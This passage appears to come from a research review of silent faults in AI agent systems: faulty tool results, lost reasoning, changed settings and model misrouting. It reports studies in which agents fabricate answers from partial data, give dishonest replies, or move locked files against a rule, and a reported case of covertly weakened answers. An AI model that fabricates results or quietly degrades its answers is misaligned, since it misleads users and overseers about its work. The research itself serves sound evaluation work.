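Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on that data. They contrast this with another explanation for fabrication, in which an agent retries repeatedly and finally makes something up. In 554 of the 609 runs with a partial or malformed result, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

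For faults that retrying couldn't fix, the researchers also compared agents by how often they retried a call that had visibly failed. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. Partial results weaken this comparison because they never visibly fail, so those runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

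A separate experiment gives better evidence because it kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty one and 16.0% with a denial. The misleading content therefore accounts for the extra 19 points over a denial. Some of the remaining 16% may be mistakes the agents would have made without any fault. The gap between misleading results and denials was 25 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only about 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in a third of runs even after a denial.

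A wrong revenue total can also spread into later work, such as a forecast and then a budget. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) notes that partial results, unlike explicit errors, stay available for later reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor to check the agents' work. It reduced fabrication overall but helped little with truncated data, because a sum of the truncated rows is consistent with what the tool returned.

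Sethi and colleagues seem to contradict this, because truncation did little harm in their tests. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values from simulated company systems, such as an account balance, and made every tool result unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support, or gave a false reason for withholding one. With a typical operator's prompt, 3.5% of replies were dishonest after a truncated result, 8.1% after an empty one, 23.3% after a corrupted one and 45.3% when the system had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". None were dishonest after a timeout or a server error.

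The difference probably comes from what the truncation removed. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas the truncated revenue table still contained numbers to add up. A cut is most dangerous when the remaining data still seems to answer the question. The 45.3% should also be read with some caution because it includes replies that repeated the placeholder as if it were the value. A user told that a balance is "[REDACTED]" is less likely to be misled than one given an invented sum.

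Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks. None told the model what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

As with memory lookups, an empty result from any tool can mean that nothing exists or that the search failed. Mazumder and Lia passed an agent only if it treated an unexpectedly empty result as missing information rather than as proof that nothing existed. The five agents they tested passed 21 of 50 such tests, compared with 43 of 50 timeout tests.

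### What agents notice

Kraishan measured whether agents notice a fault separately from whether they complete the task. The study used six models and 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a stock-trading interface. Each faulted trial had one fault, either a loud one (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or a quiet one (a corrupted value). To corrupt a value, the harness changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

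Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred in the others. A judge model read the tool result and the agent's next message, then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of those with a quiet fault and 26.8% of clean trials in which the tool call had succeeded. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault called for a different response.

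The clean trials matter because some of the 58.8% would have happened without any corruption. If false alarms are equally common in faulted trials and independent of the fault, the share of corrupted values that agents caught because of the corruption is

(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

By the same calculation, agents caught roughly 88% of loud faults, compared with 44% of quiet ones. These estimates are imprecise. With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the 58.8% runs from about 46% to 71%, and the judge agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both coded.

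Corrupted values had little effect on the final state of the environment. After corruption, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model, compared with 63.3% for two clean runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But an agent could still give the user a wrong balance without altering any record, because Kraishan changed only the value the agent read.

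The two studies' recovery rates are not comparable because Kaynar and colleagues graded the answer, while Kraishan compared the state of the environment. An agent that reported $32,000 in revenue and changed no files would count as fabricating in the first study and could count as recovered in the second.

### Earlier studies and instructions to check

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues first showed that models trust tools that fail without raising an error. They gave 300 arithmetic problems and a broken calculator to five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The calculator changed a digit, the size or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong result, and their accuracy could fall far below what they achieved with no calculator. A later benchmark, *RITE* (2026), credits *Tools Fail* with the basic test for a silent tool error, which is that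 the output has the expected format and raises no error but is wrong.

When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the calculator could be wrong raised Command-R+'s accuracy from 60% to 84% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Kraishan tried a similar remedy with Claude Haiku 4.5, adding a line that told the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The line made no difference, as agents noticed 60.6% of quiet faults without it and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but for partial results it rose from 38% to 40%.

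Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, got a better result with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 multi-step tasks, each run without faults and with four kinds of fault. Their prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover. When quiet faults affected only the first call, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. Both rates were still well below those without faults, which were above 70%.

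A likely reason for the mixed results is that a warning helps only if the model can tell that a result is wrong. A model can redo simple arithmetic or recognise an impossible value, such as the negative stock count that Zhu and colleagues give as an example of a quiet fault. But half of a revenue table can look complete, and an agent asked whether the result is what it expected may have no expectation to compare it with. The ToolMaze prompt also included instructions for recovering, while Kraishan's line included only an instruction to check.

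Even with the warning, agents in ToolMaze recovered from 81% of temporary loud faults but only about 28% of temporary quiet ones. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of loud ones and about 18% of quiet ones. Recovery could mean retrying, using another tool, or stopping when the task had become impossible.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning protects against fabrication. When they stopped agents from writing out their thinking before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% for partial results. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before answering with models from the same family that do not. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faults as problems.

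Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning. Kraishan instead compared more reasoning with less, because all the models were told to work step by step, so those without extended reasoning could still write out their reasoning. Two of Kraishan's three pairs, from DeepSeek and Qwen, are also separately trained models, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. The clearest drop in Kraishan's results, 16.6 points, was in a single family, Qwen.

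The measures also differ. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer. Kraishan relied on what the agent wrote after the fault, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Reasoning models might leave problems unmentioned more often if they work through them privately. They also changed their next action 10.4 points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, which could mean that they noticed more than they said. Kraishan suggests instead that extra reasoning helps a model more with thinking of alternatives than with checking a result, and the data fit both explanations.

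Written reasoning barely changed recovery in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, where 45.6% of answers were correct with it and 45.5% without it, so it mostly turned fabrications into honest failures rather than correct answers. Kraishan also found no reliable difference in recovery. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested a related idea by having some agents review their own failures before trying again. These agents recovered from 35 of 52 faults, while simpler agents recovered from 38 of 47. The difference could be due to chance, but the review brought no visible benefit.

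### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are older or smaller than today's leading ones. Kaynar and colleagues used two Llama models from 2024, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Kraishan also used Haiku, along with older models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and Gupta used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. ToolMaze included stronger models, such as GPT-5.5. Among its six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.9-point gain in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery from faults.

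The most recent results come from Dip and colleagues, who tested three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. In faulted runs, the catalogue service returned a wrong count with a success code, for example by ignoring the last condition. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. When the service worked, Sol was the most accurate of the three, with 98.6% of its answers correct.

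This test is harder than Kraishan's because the model received only a number, and nothing about it looked wrong. An agent could catch the fault only by running extra queries and comparing the counts. These models had no visible sign of a problem to overlook, so their high error rates show only that they rarely cross-checked a plausible result on their own.

Dip and colleagues also ran the three models on nine real public APIs, with documentation that gave one filter the wrong name. Sol and Terra each gave a wrong count in 48.9% of runs, and Luna in 75.6%. With the correct documentation, all three answered every question correctly.

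## Lost reasoning, changed settings and misrouted requests

Some faults leave every message and tool result in place, so the conversation looks complete to the user. But the harness may have removed the model's earlier reasoning or changed a setting, or a different model may be writing the replies.

### Why earlier reasoning goes back to the model

Suppose the email assistant finds an unpaid invoice in a thread that looks like advertising, so it keeps the thread. It mentions the invoice in its reasoning but tells the user only that it kept the thread. Later the user asks it to clear out the rest of the advertising. The model can see why it kept the thread only if the harness has sent back its earlier reasoning. Otherwise it has to reopen the thread or guess.

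*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares several providers' advice on whether developers should send a model's reasoning back to it. OpenAI recommends doing so, Google warns that Gemini's results can get worse without the reasoning, and DeepSeek advises discarding it. OpenAI and Google also encrypt the reasoning, so software that moves a conversation from one company's model to another's usually deletes it.

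### Prompt caching

Before a model can reply, the server has to process every token in the request. Most of those tokens were also in the previous request, so providers save the processed version for a while and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. This prompt caching makes long conversations cheaper and faster. If the harness changes something early in the history, the server has to process everything after that point again, which engineers call a cache miss. If the user stays away long enough for the provider to delete the saved version, the server has to process the whole request again.

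A cache miss can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context returns after an idle hour and their next message uses up a significant part of their allowance. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, a 1,000-token message in that session normally costs as much as 91,000 new tokens, but after the idle hour it costs as much as 901,000.

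Shortening the history can therefore increase cost. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested a harness that trimmed the history from scratch before every call. When the history included earlier reasoning, trimming cost 146% more than sending the full history on one set of tasks and 353% more on another.

### An idle hour in Claude Code

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper and faster to resume idle sessions. After an hour without activity the cache would be gone anyway, so the harness was meant to clear the older reasoning once, send a shorter request, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the harness clear older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

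The bug did more damage when a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. The harness treated the message as a new turn and cleared the reasoning behind the work in progress. Claude carried on with the task, but with less and less information about why it had chosen its approach. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

They also complained that their usage limits were running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because removing reasoning on every turn kept causing cache misses. These misses probably raised users' costs, although the change was meant to save them money.

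The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff had all missed it. One reason is that it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that opened a fresh session and finished in minutes would not trigger it. It also depended on the interaction between Claude Code's management of the history, the developer interface and the model's reasoning feature, so reviewers who read the code for only one of them could easily miss it.

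Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

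### Experiments that remove reasoning

Anthropic's account gives no figure for how much the bug lowered Claude Code's success rate. Experiments on other systems show that the effect of losing reasoning varies greatly between models.

Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history before each compaction, so the summarizer worked only from the messages and tool calls. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. These figures are rough because the sample was small. On the task of rebuilding a program, no model's score changed significantly.

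Opus 4.6 was one of the models in the Claude Code incident, but its steady score doesn't mean the bug was harmless. The bug removed reasoning on every turn, while Salle and colleagues removed it only when the harness compacted the context, which happened about five times in an Opus run. Their agent could also reread its own files afterwards.

Li, Jia and colleagues came closer to those conditions. They tested eight open-weight models on up to 794 tasks, each a conversation of two to eight turns that required tool calls. In one setup the harness deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns, and in another only from the first 40% of turns. The model always kept its reasoning for the current turn, along with every earlier action and result. The table gives the percentage of sessions that succeeded.

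| Model | All reasoning kept | First 40% of turns deleted | All earlier turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 23.8 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Size doesn't predict the result, since the three models with 32 billion parameters range from no loss to almost total failure. Training may matter more. Qwen3's standard software removes old reasoning by default, so the Qwen3 models may have learned to work without it.

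Some of the models' behaviour resembled what Claude Code's users described. When the harness deleted the reasoning from the first 40% of turns, R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical tool call in 66% of sessions, up from 17%. In one session it listed the same directory 418 times. Qwen3-8B completed one task in six calls with its reasoning and in 410 without it. Both runs counted as successes, so a test that recorded only the outcome would not have shown the difference.

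*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3–5% on multi-turn tasks from the same test suite, whereas Li, Jia and colleagues found no benefit for the same model. The difference may come from how each team set up the model. More generally, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) suggests that results are mixed because the value of old reasoning depends on where else the information is stored. The email assistant could find the unpaid invoice again by reopening the thread. But if it had inferred from several messages that a sender was the user's landlord, that conclusion might exist only in its reasoning.

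### Does losing reasoning make an assistant break rules?

These scores measure whether a task succeeded, whereas *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured whether the assistant followed a rule. The researchers asked small Qwen models to move log files into an archive without touching any locked file. From time to time, a background program locked or unlocked a file and announced which one had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The model had to work that out from the history, which always contained enough information. The researchers measured the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file.

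In runs of 16 turns, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 4.6% of attempts when the harness removed its earlier reasoning and in 1.7% when the reasoning stayed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Runs of eight turns showed no clear difference. The rule about locked files was in the request throughout, so the effect comes from losing the reasoning alone, though the result is from one small model in a simple simulated file system.

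Reasoning again before each action mattered much more. In the longer runs, the model targeted locked files in 28.5% of attempts when it neither reasoned nor had earlier reasoning to consult.

Keeping old reasoning in the request can also cause mistakes. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the file then became locked. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file 31 times if its earlier notes were in the request and 10 times if they weren't. If a user changes the instructions, an assistant that relies on its earlier conclusion that a thread is safe to delete could make the same mistake.

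### Changed settings and instructions

Two other changes to Claude Code caused complaints in the same period. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits.

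Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and users could reverse it, so this was not a silent fault. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company made high effort the default again on 7 April. It did not report whether medium effort affected how well Claude followed rules. Mouseli and Moayedi's results make that worth testing, although they compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than high effort with medium effort.

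On 16 April, Anthropic tried to make Opus 4.7 less wordy by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

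The model received what Anthropic had designed, but users had no reason to expect the change and could not see it in the conversation. InfoQ reports that one user found the instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A 3% drop is too small for most users to detect from their own work. The lower effort setting, the clearing bug and the word limit also affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked to Anthropic's engineers like a general, inconsistent decline.

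### Faults on the servers that run the model

In August and September 2025, faults on Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers. Replies could be worse even when the harness sent a correct request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarizes the company's explanation.

The routing fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, states that the fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with more affected from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model.

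The routing was also "sticky", according to Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, so a session that reached the wrong servers kept returning to them. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 requests, and 1% of the requests, or 500, go to the wrong servers. If the errors are random, the share of users who get at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

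About 390 users are affected, and most of them get only one bad reply. If the first request determines which server handles the whole session, all 500 bad replies go to about ten users. Those ten would be certain that something was wrong, but almost nobody they asked could confirm it.

A configuration error on servers with Google's AI chips corrupted the output as the model generated it. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The remaining fault was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that selects the most probable next tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, which made the reports hard to connect. The status page at first listed only two bugs.

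OpenAI found smaller problems when users complained about Codex that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. One English answer about code ended in Korean. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. The team found no single large cause for the complaints.

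Both companies described these as quality problems. A user may notice Korean in an English answer, but a token error that changed an amount or removed the word "not" would look normal.

### When a different model answers

Some model switches are deliberate. Anthropic runs automated safety checks on requests to its Fable models, and Claude's apps switch some requests about subjects such as virology or hacking to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the user gets a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The checks also cover memories, files and search results, so an email the assistant opens could cause a switch even if the user never mentioned the subject.

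Anthropic's own apps show a notice when this switch happens, but other companies' software may not. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the coding tool Cursor suspected that Opus was answering some requests. The reply confirmed that Anthropic could switch models even partway through an answer, and that Cursor had no separate indicator for it. However, when Anthropic's servers make the switch for a developer, Anthropic marks it in the response, so a harness can show it to the user.

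Developers have to turn this switching on. If they haven't, a blocked request returns a success code, with a separate field giving the reason the model stopped. A harness that checks only the success code could treat a blocked request as a finished reply.

Another deliberate change came in September 2025, when OpenAI began testing a system that moved emotional or sensitive ChatGPT messages to a different model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users got no notification. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

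*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologized and said it would make the limits visible. This was not a fault, because the software was working as intended, but a user who got a poor answer could not have told whether a fault or a deliberate limit had caused it.

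Errors can also send requests to the wrong model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a Codex subscriber noticed in February 2026 that the assistant was slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was rerouting users whose activity looked like hacking, and a bug had apparently made it flag some of them wrongly. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes OpenAI's plan to add notices about such rerouting. Perplexity, an AI search company, also gave users answers from the wrong model. Its chief executive blamed an engineering bug, according to the blog of remio, a software vendor.

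*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that providers may also substitute a model to save money or cope with heavy demand. Similarly, the harness can give part of a task to a cheaper model. InfoQ reports that Reddit users complained that Claude Code passed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

Substitution makes safety tests harder to interpret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the safety and quality of official services and unofficial resellers. It warns that a safety result from an unverified service may describe a different model from the one named, and that a difference in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause. Even with official access, a test result can combine replies from different models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which Fable 5 refused about 35%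 of the tasks and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The testing company Vals AI published separate scores with and without the replies from Opus.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an assistant breaks more rules after a switch to another model mid-conversation. Chen's compaction tests suggest it could. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek did, so a conversation that is fairly safe with one model can be much less safe when another continues it.

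## How often users can see these faults

No major AI provider appears to publish how often silent faults occur per conversation. Such a rate would be

silent-fault rate = conversations with at least one silent fault ÷ all conversations in the same period

To count these faults, someone would have to record each request as the model received it and compare it with what the operator intended. A provider has the requests but often doesn't know what the operator intended. For example, if a request arrives without a system prompt, the operator may have lost the prompt or never written one. The operator knows what it intended but can't observe a fault on the provider's servers.

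The denominator matters too. Harnesses don't compact short chats, so a rate across all conversations could look low even if compaction often lost rules in long ones. The published figures also count different things. Anthropic gave its 2025 routing fault as a share of requests, OpenAI gave its language-switching bug as a share of sessions, and Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 19% of users' constraints. Their 44 sessions averaged about six constraints each. If each constraint had an independent 19% chance of being dropped, the share of sessions that lost at least one would be

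1 − 0.81⁶ ≈ 0.72

Losses probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true share is likely lower. It would also apply only to coding sessions long enough to be compacted.

### What each party can observe

The table shows the evidence each party would normally have if the operator logs its requests and tool results. Without those logs, the operator has little more evidence than the user.

| Fault | User | Operator | Model provider | Model |
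|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The full conversation, still on the screen | A shortened request, unless the provider's server made the cut | A normal request, or a record of its own cut | The remaining messages |
| Missing system prompt | Perhaps a change in tone | A request without the prompt | A valid request | No operator rules |
| Compaction | A notice in some products | The summary, unless it is encrypted | The summary, if its servers handle it | The summary |
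| Unsaved turn | A message that may still be on the screen | A gap in the stored history | A storage error, if it stores the history | Perhaps a reference to something absent |
| Memory not retrieved | An answer that ignores the fact | A timeout or an empty result | A normal request, unless it runs the memory system | An empty result, or nothing |
| Loud tool fault | A failed call, if the product displays it | The error | The error text in the next request | The error, unless the harness hides it |
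| Quiet tool fault | A plausible answer | A success code | A plausible result | A plausible result |
| Lost reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | A request without the reasoning | More cache misses | Earlier actions without the reasons |
| Changed settings | Faster or poorer replies | The setting, if its harness sends it | The setting in each request | Usually nothing |
| Misrouted request | Perhaps an odd reply | The model's name in the response, which may not reveal a server fault | Routing logs | Usually nothing |

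The user's screen can be misleading because it often still shows text that the model no longer receives. An operator can find many of the faults by comparing its logs with the request it meant to send. Only the provider has data from enough customers to notice that one group of servers is producing worse answers. When a tool fails silently, none of them sees an obvious sign, so someone would have to check the tool's result against its source.

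### Notices in current products

Claude Code's compaction message and Codex's warning about repeated compactions don't show users which rules survived. In one reported case, Codex failed to compact a full session and displayed an error with an instruction to start a new thread. A compaction that succeeds but drops a rule produces no such error. Claude's own apps label model switches, but Cursor did not.

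Tool displays can help when an action is visibly wrong. Summer Yue could see her OpenClaw agent's deletion commands and tried to stop it. But a search that wrongly returns nothing would look like any other completed call. Similarly, a list of the memories behind an answer would show which notes reached the model, but the user would have to remember the penicillin note to notice it was missing.

Users can miss even a clear notice. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it explained the change in a dialog. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that the program also displayed the setting the first few times a user opened it. One user replied that they had learned of the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

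Some limits change without notice. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The 272K Reality* that Codex users discovered in July 2026 that their effective context window with GPT-5.6 Sol had shrunk from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. The model's published limit was 1.05 million tokens. If the harness compacts at the same fraction of the window, a session in the smaller window would reach compaction after about 27% less text.

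### What status pages record

Providers report current problems on public status pages. The table classifies 25 consecutive entries each for OpenAI and Claude, using copies of the official notices in Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) and *Claude API Outage History* (2026). The OpenAI entries run from 22 October to 14 November 2026 and cover all OpenAI products. The Claude entries run from 26 July to 1 October and cover incidents that affected the developer interface.

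| Subject of the entry | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests, sign-ins, payments or features | 19 | 23 |
| Slow replies | 0 | 1 |
| "Degraded" service with no further explanation | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong or lower-quality answers | 0 | 0 |
| Cost data or customer support | 4 | 0 |

None of the 50 entries clearly describes wrong answers, which suggests that such entries are uncommon. Some may still exist, because even if 6% of all entries described wrong answers, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 5% of the time. The sample also covers only what companies report, so it doesn't measure how often their assistants give wrong answers.

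Anthropic and OpenAI have both posted such entries at other times. Anthropic's report on the 2025 server faults described degraded output quality. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) copies an OpenAI notice from 14 August 2026 about incomplete or malformed replies and "unexpected content". OpenAI classed the incident, which lasted about 11 hours, as minor.

The phrase "degraded performance" usually refers to failed or slow requests rather than a change in the assistant's behavior. Seven of the 25 Claude entries have the phrase or a close variant in their titles, and the updates for six of them show that requests were failing. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also concerns elevated errors. OpenAI used the label for slow compaction in *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026).

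When a company gives no detail, users can't tell which meaning applies. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected developer services and said the company was investigating "a potential issue". The incident lasted 77 minutes. OpenAI's later updates did not state whether replies had been slow, missing or wrong, what share of requests were affected, or whether customers should recheck any work.

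Uptime figures don't show how often users can see these faults. In late August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported uptime of 99.36% for claude.ai over 90 days. If a request lost its system prompt and the assistant still replied fluently, the service would presumably count as up. OpenAI combines its availability figures across subscription tiers, models and error types, so a severe problem for a small group may barely change the combined figure.

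An open incident is also weak evidence that a particular reply was faulty. By Pingoru's count, OpenAI had at least one incident open for 48% of the hours in the first part of November. Those incidents included declined Mastercard payments and delayed cost data, which were unrelated to the quality of answers.

Some entries about outages contain a warning relevant to silent faults. After an hour of errors on 29 September, Anthropic said some messages sent during that time "may not have been saved". A user returning to a conversation would need to know this, because a missing message could affect later replies.

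### How long detection and explanation took

The dates below come from company notices and accounts, except for the length of the GPT-5.6 Terra incident, which comes from IsDown.

| Incident | Onset | First user reports | Fix | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults on Claude's servers | 5 August 2025 | No date given; Anthropic opened an incident in early September | From 4 September, with mitigations for every identified cause by 12 September | Partial on 9 September, full on 17 September |
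| Missing ChatGPT memories | Not given | Not given | No date given | Notice on 6 November 2025, with no cause |
| Reasoning cleared in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Mixed with complaints that began by early March | 10 April | 23 April |
| Word limit in Claude Code's system prompt | 16 April 2026 | Not given | 20 April | 23 April |
| Malformed GPT-5.6 Terra replies | 14 August 2026 | Not given | About 11 hours later | Symptoms described during the incident |

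The full explanation of the 2025 server faults came 43 days after the first one began. The explanation of the bug that cleared Claude Code's reasoning came 28 days after the bug began and 13 days after the fix. Incidents with failed requests can get fuller explanations. After errors and delays on 2 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the start and end times, the effects on each service and the root cause. In its updates on the missing memories, OpenAI said only that it had identified a root cause.

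User reports were important in finding several of these faults. Anthropic said it was able to identify and fix the 2026 problems because people used Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. It also thanked users for detailed reports about the 2025 server faults. Tibo said that when users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI found "no immediate evidence" of a decline in its own use or its main product metrics. OpenAI planned to link feedback to specific servers and hardware so that it would notice an unusual number of complaints about one group.

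Complaints are a poor measure of how often these faults occur. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before the reasoning bug existed, and at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Users also had different problems at the same time. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, a Microsoft researcher describes two weeks of sloppy work and ignored instructions with effort set to the maximum. The lower default effort could not explain those problems, but the reasoning bug might.

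Users lose even this evidence when the work is automated. A user quoted by InfoQ points out that people notice a drop in quality during a conversation, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". Wu's personal assistant ran scheduled jobs, and its faults went unnoticed for up to 60 days. Someone eventually found all of these faults, so they can't show how long undiscovered ones last.

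Anthropic's early responses also affected what users could learn. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then described some of the changes as improvements made for users, and finally published its account of the faults. Anthropic denied that it had not been transparent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users suspected the company of weakening Claude to save computing power, and that Anthropic denied doing so. Users could not check this themselves without the server records.

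### The audit of 6,852 session files

Claude Code saves session logs on the user's computer, so users have some evidence of their own. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that on 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint based on such logs. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo wrote that the team had "data mined months of logs" after noticing a decline that began in February.

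A copy of the analysis appears in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April, and includes 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The person who posted it wrote that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data", so the logs may not all be Laurenzo's.

Most of the reasoning blocks (10,725) had no readable text, so the analysis estimated their length from the length of their signatures, the strings of characters that the server attaches to each block. In the 7,146 blocks that did have text, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month.

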